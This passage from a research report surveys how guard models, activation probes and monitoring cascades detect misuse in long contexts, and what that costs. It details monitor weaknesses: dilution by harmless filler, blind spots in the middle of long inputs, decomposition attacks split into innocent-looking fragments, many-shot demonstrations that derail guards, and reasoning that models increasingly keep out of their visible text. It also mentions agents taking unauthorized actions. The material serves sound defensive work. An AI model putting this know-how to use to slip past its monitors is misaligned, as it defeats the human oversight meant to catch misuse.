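Restricting access to a database may be more reliable than judging its contents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without sensitive knowledge and connect it to a specialist database only for trusted users. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, restrict access inside the model by training a separate module for each sensitive subject, such as virology, and switching it off for users who don't need it. In models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as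 filtering. Neither arrangement helps if the same information is on the open web and the model can search it.

### Skills that documents don't teach

Some dangerous projects require tacit skill, the practical know-how that people acquire in a laboratory and seldom write down. For these projects, restoring the written knowledge restores only part of the ability. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it extra biology training to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. The model became very good at answering written questions, including ones meant to test tacit knowledge, but it remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

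Of the protections that remain once a model can search, this one will probably weaken least as models get better at reading, because better reading doesn't supply knowledge that nobody wrote down. But it limits the user more than the model, and it may weaken for other reasons. The gpt-oss result dates from August 2025, and a model that diagnoses failed experiments well could replace some of the experience a novice lacks. That help would matter whether the model learned the underlying biology in training or read it in a retrieved paper.

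## Guard models and probes on long inputs

Guard models and probes read the same text as the model they protect, so longer inputs can weaken them too. Developers train and test most guard models on short texts. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 open guard models on inputs of 256 to 32,768 words (about 340 to 44,000 tokens). Two of the models have both a strict and a loose mode, which makes 15 configurations.

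### Harmful text in harmless surroundings

The researchers took short samples with existing labels of safe or unsafe from 17 public test sets, and surrounded each one with harmless text from Wikipedia. The correct verdict therefore stayed the same at every length. Between the shortest and longest inputs, average recall of unsafe samples fell by 50 percentage points, while average recall of safe samples fell by only 1 point. These are the results for six of the guards:

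| Guard model | Unsafe caught, 256 words | Unsafe caught, 4,096 words | Unsafe caught, 32,768 words | Safe wrongly flagged, 256 words | Safe wrongly flagged, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
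| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% |

Average recall of safe samples stayed steady because failures in different guards offset each other. In 11 of the 15 configurations, recall of safe samples rose with length because the guard labelled more of both the safe and unsafe samples as safe. At 16,000 words, ShieldGemma caught no unsafe samples and wrongly flagged no safe ones. Recall of safe samples fell for other guards, mostly because they stopped answering in the required format, which Chen, Wu and Hu counted as an error. WildGuard broke the format on about 40% of the longest inputs.

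GPT-OSS-SafeGuard held up best. It is built on GPT-OSS-20B, the model whose refusals hardly changed in Dai and Patel's many-shot tests, but nobody has shown that the two results have the same cause.

Adding filler makes an input longer but also reduces the share of it that is harmful, which is called dilution. To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, the researchers built a second set of inputs that were harmful throughout, by repeating each unsafe sample until it reached the target length.

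| Input | Unsafe caught, 256 words | Unsafe caught, 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler added | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| Harmful text repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

Length alone seems to explain about a third of the loss, and dilution most of the rest. This split is approximate because repetition also puts harmful text at the beginning and end of the input, where the guards detected it best. In prompts of about 16,000 words, recall was 31 points higher for samples at either end than for samples in the middle.

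A test on six of the guards supports this explanation. On inputs of roughly 8,000 to 32,000 words, the guards caught 47.8% of the unsafe samples. They caught 70.2% when the researchers blocked their access to everything except the harmful passage. When only an equal amount of filler was visible, the guards still flagged 24.0% of the inputs. Some of their correct flags on long inputs may therefore have been responses to the filler rather than the harmful passage.

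The researchers traced the loss to attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current computation. When the guards classified the longest inputs, attention to the harmful passage was between a third and a fifth of its level on the shortest inputs. As attention to the passage fell, so did the margin by which the guards favored "unsafe" over "safe".

Other kinds of filler also reduced recall, by 41 points for real conversations, 35 for code and 33 for Chinese text. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found a similar effect when general-purpose language models had to pick out harmful sentences. As the number of harmless sentences grew, the models found fewer of the harmful ones and made more wrong selections.

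The guards in *LongGuard* caught about a third of the unsafe samples when the harmful passage made up less than 0.5% of the text. Dilution could be much more severe in current context windows. A 200-token request in a million tokens would be 0.02% of the text, and *LongGuard* reports no measurements at that length.

### Averages, maximums and windows

Dilution is easiest to see in a simple probe that scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose it gives harmless tokens 0.1 and harmful tokens 0.9, and flags any input that averages above 0.3. A 100-token request with 50 harmful tokens averages 0.5, so the probe flags it. If the same 50 tokens appear in a 10,000-token input, the average is (50 × 0.9 + 9,950 × 0.1)/10,000, or 0.104, compared with 0.100 for an entirely harmless input, so the probe misses them.

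Using the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem, since the maximum is 0.9 at any length. But if one harmless token in 100,000 scores above 0.3, the chance that a harmless input contains at least one such token is 0.1% at 100 tokens, about 10% at 10,000 and more than 99.99% at a million.

A compromise is to average the scores within a short window, slide the window along the input and take the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, a single score of 0.9 among scores of 0.1 raises the average only to 0.18, while ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 0.9 still give 0.9. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) introduced this method for probes.

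Kramár and colleagues compared these approaches on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short single requests, and set the thresholds on short examples too. To make long test inputs, they combined requests with large amounts of open-source code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

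| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with long training inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Maximum-score probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
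| Maximum-score probe, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as monitor | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The linear probe missed nearly every long attack, as expected from the worked example. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but it still computes an average. Its weights add up to one, so hundreds of thousands of code tokens can together outweigh a short request even if each has very little weight.

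The maximum-score probes have the opposite problem. Each probe has several "heads" that score the tokens in different ways, and it adds up the highest score from each head. One version caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 82% of the harmless inputs. Results for this type of probe varied widely between training runs, so the 82% rate may not be typical.

Kramár and colleagues chose the ten-token window for their further experiments. It lowered the miss rate on long attacks from 87.9% to 3.0% without long training examples. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, also produced designs that rely on maximum scores. The differences between the best few designs were too small to rank them reliably.

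Dilution can also affect language models used as monitors. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on long attacks than on short ones. A cheap model that performs well on short inputs may therefore be a poor monitor for an agent with a long history.

Judging by these results and *LongGuard*, the length problem looks much more tractable for probes than for guard models. However, the probe results cover only one kind of misuse, with code as the filler, and each long attack contained a complete harmful request in one place. Gradual escalation and disguise are now bigger weaknesses for the chosen probe than length. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

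### Splitting the input for a guard model

Guard models can use a similar approach without retraining. Chen, Wu and Hu split long inputs into segments of 64 to 512 words, ran the guard on each and treated the whole input as unsafe if the guard flagged any segment. They chose each guard's segment length based on the input's length and whether it was a user's prompt or a model's answer.

They also tried attention sharpening, which makes the few attention heads that focus most on harmful passages concentrate more strongly on the tokens they already weight most heavily. This requires access to the guard's internals, while splitting works with any guard.

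The table gives averages for six guards. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct), and a perfect score is 100. The two attack sets contain no harmless inputs, so they measure only recall.

| Test | No repair | Splitting | Attention sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main *LongGuard* test (F1) | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Many-shot attacks (recall) | 73.6% | 100% | 79.8% |
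| Harmful requests in long harmless text (recall) | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Long answers, first set (F1) | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Long answers, second set (F1) | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| Safe samples wrongly flagged, main test | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |

Averaged over the five tests, splitting raised the score by 21.8 points and sharpening raised it by 12.6. On the longest inputs in the main test, splitting raised F1 from 40.2 to 79.4, close to the 85.0 scored on the shortest inputs. The gain came mostly from guards that had done badly before. PolyGuard's average did not improve, and Qwen3Guard's rose by less than 2 points.

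The perfect result on many-shot attacks is less impressive than it seems because the guard can detect harmful demonstrations in segment after segment. The results without splitting are more informative, with the guards' recall falling from 93% on many-shot prompts of about 4,000 words to 39% on the longest ones, of up to 58,000 words. Dilution probably doesn't explain this drop, because most of the text was harmful.

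One possible reason is that guard models, being language models, can also learn from demonstrations. YuFeng-XGuard failed to give a valid verdict on 88% of the many-shot prompts, which Chen, Wu and Hu attribute to the demonstrations controlling its answers. Splitting limits how many demonstrations the guard reads at once, which may protect it where better attention to harmful text would not. Sharpening raised YuFeng-XGuard's recall from 11% to only 32%, while splitting raised it to 100%.

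Splitting has the same drawback as a maximum-score probe, because every additional segment is another chance for a false alarm. With 256-word segments, the guards wrongly flagged 14% of safe samples that were 256 words long, 39% at 16,000 words and 45% at 32,000. With 64-word segments, they wrongly flagged 75% of safe samples at 32,000 words.

If the rate for 256-word segments kept rising by 6 points with each doubling, it would be about 74% for a million-token input. Ordinary traffic should start from a much lower rate, since many of the safe samples came from tests designed to look harmful. But its rate could also rise faster, because the researchers removed any filler passage that their filtering guards flagged as unsafe, and a company can't do that with its customers' documents.

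### Harm spread over harmless-looking parts

Splitting a long input into segments works only if at least one segment looks harmful when the guard reads it alone. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls this case direct harm and distinguishes it from decomposition attacks, in which an attacker divides a harmful goal into requests that look innocent separately. The parts can have unrelated requests between them and may go to different tools or agents.

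*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) tested monitors that examine one step at a time in systems with several agents. The monitors could still detect an attack split into fragments when individual fragments contained suspicious evidence, such as unusual encoding, but they did no better than chance when every fragment looked harmless.

Guard models and probes may be especially weak on long inputs because they seem to rely heavily on surface features. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave such monitors written rules along with cases to judge. Deleting a rule or replacing it with another didn't change their accuracy. The monitors apparently recognized cases that looked like violations without applying the rule, so they may miss an attack split into parts that don't look like violations individually.

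Longer segments are more likely to contain all the parts of an attack, but they dilute each part more. With the ten-token window that worked so well for Gemini, the probe does not combine evidence from distant passages, although the activations it reads can carry some information from earlier text.

Filtering retrieved pages one by one has the same limitation. Checking the model's answer should help, since the harmful information is then in one place. Checking answers is less useful for an agent that carries out a harmful plan in many small steps and never writes it down in full.

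A monitor can also keep a record of suspicious activity across conversations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested this on 50 cyberattack tasks spread over several conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every attack conversation, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75% and wrongly flagged 2.7%.

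With a hundred harmless conversations for every attack conversation, the monitor with a record caught 85% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to wrongly flag 9.0% to catch as many attacks. This is a useful improvement, but the monitor with a record still missed about one attack in seven and could connect only the conversations it had seen.

A model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, could reveal a harmful purpose that no single input makes obvious. It may also be much shorter than the context, which would reduce dilution. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor through their visible reasoning.

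OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies some likely causes. Models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI measured these two abilities as imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would work, and expects increases in both to make reasoning harder to monitor as models become more capable.

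## What inference-time monitoring costs

Developers can repair much of the accuracy that monitors lose on long inputs, but whether they run those monitors on every token of every session depends on the cost. The cost of computation is the easiest to calculate, though false alarms may cost more.

### Computation per token

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) gives formulas for the computation a monitor adds. A text monitor, such as a guard model, uses each of its P weights in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so reading L tokens takes about 2PL operations. A rolling probe, which averages scores within a short window, takes about 2LH operations to score the tokens and another 2L to average the scores, where H is the number of activations per token at the layer the probe reads (the hidden size).

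For an input of a million tokens, a text monitor with 8 billion weights and a model with a hidden size of 8,192, the costs are

text monitor: 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations

rolling probe: 2 × 10⁶ × 8,192 + 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations

The text monitor needs about a million times as many operations as the probe. The ratio in these formulas is close to P/H at any length. Guan and colleagues got a similar ratio, about 760,000, when comparing the 4-billion-weight Qwen3Guard with a rolling probe on Qwen2.5 32B.

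The first formula underestimates the compute needed for long inputs because it leaves out the comparisons between tokens. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096), dense attention over a million tokens would add roughly 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, sixteen times the number the formula gives.

The probe's advantage disappears if a developer has to replay the text through another model to get the activations. Guan and colleagues did this when they used Qwen2.5 32B to check answers from a 14B model. Replaying an interaction of about 440 tokens takes roughly 2.8 × 10¹³ operations, eight times as many as running Qwen3Guard on it.

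The same test suggests how far a monitor can make up for weakened training. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the success rate of jailbreaks against the 14B model from 5.8% to 50.0%. Blocking the answers that the probe flagged cut that rate to 4.2%, while wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. The attackers did not adapt to the probe.

Low-compute probes lose some accuracy, but less than the difference in computation suggests. When Guan and colleagues had monitors check answers as the model wrote them, Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the safe ones, while the rolling probe caught 91.3% and wrongly flagged 1.7%. The text monitors did better on complete answers.

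A probe that uses slightly more compute can classify prompts better. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, attached probes to a Llama model with 3 billion weights and tested them on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. The simplest probe had an F1 of 53.3. One with 35 million weights reached 72.9, compared with 70.8 for the guard model WildGuard, which has 7 billion. A separate guard model also takes up memory, and one with 8 billion weights at two bytes each needs 16 gigabytes before it processes any input.

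A probe can also use less computation on easy inputs. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear score and, only while the estimated probability of harm stays near the middle, add terms that multiply activations together. This was about as accurate as always using every term, and on average it used only slightly more parameters than a linear probe. However, their probe averages activations over the whole input, so a long session would probably dilute the signal of harm.

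### Rereading a growing session

A monitor for an agent has to give a verdict many times during a session. Suppose a session grows to a million tokens in 200 equal steps, and the monitor rereads the whole session at each step. It reads 5,000 tokens, then 10,000, then 15,000 and so on:

5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 5,000 × 20,100 = 100.5 million tokens

A monitor that rereads the session so far after each of n equal steps reads (n + 1)/2 times the length of the finished session. At GPT-6 Luna's long-input price of 20 cents per million tokens, monitoring a million-token session this way would cost up to $20, compared with 20 cents for reading it once at the end.

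With caching, the monitor would ideally process only the 5,000 new tokens at each step and reuse 99% of what it reads. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured lower reuse rates in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, with 86.4% for Kimi K3 and 82.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when the models judged agent sessions piece by piece. At 85% reuse, the monitor in the example would still process about 15 million tokens from scratch. Caching also requires the earlier text to stay the same, so an agent that replaces its history with a summary makes much of the cache useless.

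*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that reuses the monitored model's own cache of the conversation. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation, and Claude answers in a few tokens. Because no second model has to read the conversation, this adds little computation even when the conversation is long.

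Chunking limits how much the monitor reads at each step. If it reads only the 5,000 new tokens, the total is a million tokens, but the monitor can't connect the new tokens with anything earlier. If it also rereads the previous 20,000 tokens, the total is about 5 million, still about a twentieth of the total for rereading everything at each step.

A stateful probe instead keeps a small summary of the session and updates it with every token. The summary can be a single number, as in the probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It keeps a moving average:

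new average = α × latest score + (1 − α) × old average

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older scores fade. The probe never rereads anything, so the millionth token takes no more computation than the tenth. But a single average stores little about what came earlier, which is a reason to give a probe a larger memory.

### The Iris Cyber Probe

Reflection AI, an AI developer, built a probe with such a memory, the Iris Cyber Probe, for its model Beam, which has 501 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token. At each token, the probe takes 5,120 activations from one layer of Beam and compresses them into 64 numbers. It uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers, from which it calculates a harm score between 0 and 1. The probe has about 350,000 weights.

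Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on about a million labelled chunks of agent sessions. A chunk is one request, action or explanation, and a language model labelled each as harmful or harmless under Reflection AI's rules on cybersecurity. Labelling each chunk separately let the probe learn that a refusal is harmless even if it follows a harmful request. Probes trained with a single label per session were much worse at locating harm, though slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any.

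Alfano and colleagues then set the probe's thresholds so that it would flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set. They did the same for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that they used as a text monitor. These are the results on new data, with a stricter 1% setting for comparison:

| Measure | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught (5% setting) | 93.1% | 72.7% |
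| Harmless chunks flagged (5% setting) | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught (5% setting) | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged (5% setting) | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmful sessions caught (1% setting) | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged (1% setting) | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Iris's 20-point advantage is in finding the harmful part of a session. At the 5% setting, the two monitors were almost equally good at deciding which sessions contained harm. Iris also flagged more harmless chunks, but it stayed ahead when Alfano and colleagues compared the monitors at equal false-alarm rates.

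This test favoured Iris because the same labelling process produced both its training data and the test answers. Kimi K3 had only the written rules and one attempt at each chunk. On single requests from CyberSecEval, an outside test set, Kimi K3 and two other text monitors did better than Iris when false alarms had to stay below 10%.

Very long sessions are also rare in the data. The median test session has about 19,000 tokens and the longest about 221,000. Detection got worse for both Iris and the text monitors as the preceding text grew longer. Only 29 sessions in that comparison reached 128,000 tokens, and differences in content could explain some of the decline.

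Alfano and colleagues estimate that the Iris probe uses about 690,000 operations per token, roughly 0.0015% of what Beam's 23 billion active weights require. The measured slowdown was much larger. With 64 users at once and Beam on four graphics processors (GPUs), throughput (the number of tokens Beam writes per second) fell by 0.6% when the probe had a fifth GPU to itself and by 4.8% when it shared one of Beam's. The operation count leaves out the time spent moving activations and waiting for scores.

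The 0.6% figure also does not account for the extra GPU. Five GPUs did slightly less work than four did without the probe, so throughput per GPU fell by about 20%. Sharing a GPU is therefore more efficient unless one scoring GPU can serve several copies of the model.

Alfano and colleagues tested whether Iris could stop attacks that got past Beam's own safeguards by replaying attacks from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Of 15,507 attempts, 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. Iris flagged 1,171 of the successful ones before Beam began its answer and another 24 during the answer. The remaining 87 are 0.56% of all attempts.

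This is a large reduction, but Reflection AI was testing its own product, and Shade had no feedback from Iris. An attacker who could see which attempts the probe blocked would keep looking for ones it missed. Shade tried to get 88 kinds of harmful behaviour from Beam. At least one attack succeeded for 77 of them without Iris and for 16 with it. For an attacker who needs to succeed only once, 16 out of 88 is probably a better measure of the remaining risk than 0.56%.

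### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers now need much less computation than the first version did in 2025. They are monitors trained on artificial examples that follow written rules, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it hard to deploy widely.

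Later that year, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried reading the protected model's activations instead, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size and needed almost no extra computation. Retraining only the model's final layer as a detector worked better than using a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size.

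The January 2026 paper compares four systems. The second, an exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the request, because a disguised answer can look harmless on its own. The third puts a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier, and the fourth uses a probe as the first stage. A serious weakness here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

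| System | Computation, compared with the first | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. Its probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. If the first system in the table had the same 23% overhead as the original, the final system's overhead is around 0.8%. This estimate is rough because Anthropic changed the models along the way.

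Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% came before the new design's exchange classifier and probe were added, because Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design already refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% figure comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything.

Attackers found too few weaknesses in the last three systems to rank them, but Anthropic evidently reduced the computation needed for monitoring without an obvious loss of protection. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. The paper's separate comparison of probes and classifiers used conversations of at most 20,000 tokens, so it provides little evidence about inputs of a million tokens.

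### Monitors in production in late 2026

Google DeepMind's experiments led to the probes that now check for cyberattack misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model monitor. They acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

Anthropic has used self-assessment alongside its other classifiers since June 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. With Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, not the share of all misuse that the system catches.

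Self-assessment should improve as Claude improves, since the same model responds to the conversation and judges it. But in long contexts, the demonstrations that may have weakened the model's refusals could also influence its judgement.

OpenAI monitors its own models' behaviour as well as its customers' requests. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with activation probes and escalates to a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people. The system is meant to catch unauthorized actions by agents early enough for staff to intervene. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added blocking safeguards and isolated test environments to the list of protections, which cover a model from training to public release.

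Anthropic and OpenAI have both built versions of a cascade. The descriptions of these systems all come from the companies themselves, so they are good evidence of what the companies have built but weaker evidence of how well it works.

### False alarms and human review

Suppose a company handles a million sessions, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. A monitor with a 5% false positive rate wrongly flags 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless sessions. If it catches 94% of the harmful ones, as Iris did, it flags 940 of them, so only about one flag in 54 is correct.

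A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful sessions. At a false positive rate of 1%, Iris's recall is 80.2%, so the company would have 9,990 false alarms and catch 802 harmful sessions. Compared with the first threshold, this one would flag about 40,000 fewer harmless sessions and miss about 140 more harmful ones.

Ordinary traffic may have a lower false-alarm rate than these, because the harmless sessions used to set Iris's thresholds were deliberately difficult. At its 5% setting, Iris flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, a rate that would produce about 5,600 false alarms in the example. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03% when it judged whole sessions.

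A second monitor can remove most of the remaining false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 49,950 harmless sessions that reached it, about 500 would be left. This assumes the monitors make independent mistakes, which is unlikely to be entirely true. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, so combining a probe with a text classifier probably works better than combining two text classifiers.

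If human reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 49,950 harmless sessions, they would need about 4,200 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. Five minutes is also far too short to read a long session. At 250 words a minute, a million-token session would take 50 hours.

Reviewers of long sessions therefore depend on the monitor to direct them to the right passage, and Iris's ability to locate harm could save the most money here. Iris is still imprecise within harmful sessions, where it flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless, although Alfano and colleagues thought many of these did look harmful. Anthropic's self-assessment gives reviewers a priority score, the type of harm and a one-sentence explanation. At OpenAI, automated investigators work on cases before people see them.

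How much monitoring disrupts users depends on what happens after a flag. Users may not notice an extra check, but wrongly blocking a session could interrupt an agent after hours of work. Alfano and colleagues set their false alarm limit for whole sessions because a single wrong flag can interrupt a session.

### Delay and privacy

To prevent harm, a monitor has to finish its check before the user sees the answer or the agent acts. In Reflection AI's speed test, the system held back each token until Iris had scored it. With 64 users and a shared GPU, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The median time for a whole response rose from 3.16 to 3.72 seconds, or to 3.50 seconds with a separate GPU for the probe.

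Fast scores help only if the probe detects the harm soon enough. Among 2,828 harmful sessions, Iris raised its first flag before or during the first harmful chunk in 66% and later in 28%. It never flagged the other 6%. A late flag may still stop the rest of an attack, but it can't undo what an agent has already done.

Text monitors sometimes flag harm earlier in an answer than probes do. In Guan and colleagues' test, Qwen3Guard typically raised its first alarm 3% of the way through a harmful answer, compared with 14% for the rolling probe. But running a second model also takes time, and the developer has to hold back the answer while it runs.

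Self-assessment happens after the model responds, so it doesn't have to delay the response, but it can't stop the response from reaching the user. It is better suited to finding accounts or campaigns that repeatedly misuse the model. If an agent works in many steps, a check after one step could still prevent the next.

Monitoring affects privacy mainly through what the company stores and who can read it. A probe that calculates a score and keeps nothing else exposes little. Sending the session to a reviewer exposes much more, especially if the context contains a customer's code, a person's email or dozens of retrieved documents. If people reviewed every flag in the million-session example, they would open 49,950 harmless sessions to find 940 harmful ones.

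Some ways of making monitors more accurate require companies to keep more data. A monitor that connects suspicious activity across conversations needs a record of earlier ones. Training on real traffic also helps. More than half of Iris's 52,387 training conversations came from deployment data, and when Alfano and colleagues trained it only on artificial sessions, it was much worse at finding harm in deployment and vendor data. Google DeepMind removed personal information from the user traffic it used to measure false alarms. Doing so reduces the privacy risk, but it is harder to do reliably for a million tokens of mixed files and messages than for a short question.

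## A forecast of how much safety work moves to monitoring

Cost no longer seems to be the main limit on monitoring, at least for probes. The share of harm that monitors will have to stop by the end of 2028 depends more on how often trained models give way to their context, and on whether monitors still work on the same inputs. Eight sets of evidence bear on this:

| Evidence | What the context supplied | Models | Size of the effect | Did training reduce it? |
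|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | More room for text | Models of 2023 to 2025 | Longest windows grew about 30-fold a year, then stalled | Not applicable |
| Anthropic | 4 to 205 harmful demonstrations | Claude 2.0 | Harmful answers to deceptive requests rose from 0.4% to 72.7% | It raised the starting resistance but not the exponent |
| Arora and colleagues | Harmful demonstrations | Llama 3.1 8B | Enough demonstrations brought the harmful behaviour back | It lowered only the prior |
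| Dai and Patel | 48 harmful and 16 harmless demonstrations | Gemma 4 31B | Compliance rose from 22.4% to 68.3% | Probably in GPT-OSS-20B, which hardly changed |
| An and colleagues | Five Wikipedia passages | Llama 3 8B | Unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 7.9% with safe passages and 31.5% with unsafe ones | Unclear, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed with safe passages |
| *Deep Ignorance* | An abstract with the missing facts | Filtered models with 6.9 billion weights | Scores rose from near chance to near the unfiltered model's | Circuit breaking did, until fine-tuning removed it |
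| *LongGuard* | Harmless filler around a harmful passage | 15 guard configurations | Recall fell from 76.0% to 25.1% | Not tested, but splitting the input recovered most of the loss |
| Alfano and colleagues | Recorded attacks | Beam with the Iris probe | Successful attempts fell from 8.27% to 0.56% | Not tested |

An average of these effects would mean little, because they include compliance rates, test scores and a monitor's recall. But the comparison suggests that training is most likely to hold against demonstrations, where it has done best over the lengths that researchers have tested. It has done worst against supplied facts, because a model trained on filtered data can read an abstract about as well as any other model. Monitors will therefore probably take over more of the safety work for requests that depend on specialist knowledge, such as help with biological weapons, than for requests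 for insults or bad advice.

Damage to monitors also looks easier to repair than damage to refusals, because splitting a long input works on an existing guard model without retraining. But most of the evidence for this fix comes from artificial inputs, which Chen, Wu and Hu list as a limitation.

### The arithmetic of the burden share

Let p be the share of harmful attempts that the trained model lets through, and r the monitor's recall on those attempts. Then

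residual risk = p(1 − r)

safety burden share = pr / (1 − p(1 − r))

In the test of Iris on Beam, p was 8.27% and the residual was 0.56%, so r was 1 − 0.56/8.27, or 93.2%. The monitor stopped 7.71% of all attempts, and the model and monitor together stopped 99.44%, so the burden share was 7.71/99.44, or 7.8%.

The next table shows what happens if p rises. The values of 30% and 60% are scenarios, not measurements.

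| p | Recall needed to keep the residual at 0.56% | Burden share at that recall | Residual if recall stays at 93.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.27% | 93.2% | 7.8% | 0.56% |
| 30% | 98.1% | 29.6% | 2.0% |
| 60% | 99.1% | 59.8% | 4.1% |

When recall is high, the burden share is close to p. If p is 60%, the monitor's miss rate has to fall from 6.8% to 0.9% to keep the residual steady, which is a larger improvement than the change in recall suggests.

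Iris comes near the higher figures only on some kinds of data. Alfano and colleagues found that, at its 5% setting, Iris caught 98.1% of harmful sessions from the data vendor Handshake and 97.8% of those from Reflection AI's own automated attacks. It caught 92.5% of those in deployment data and 89.8% of those from Gray Swan. It also wrongly flagged 9.6% of harmless sessions in the Handshake data.

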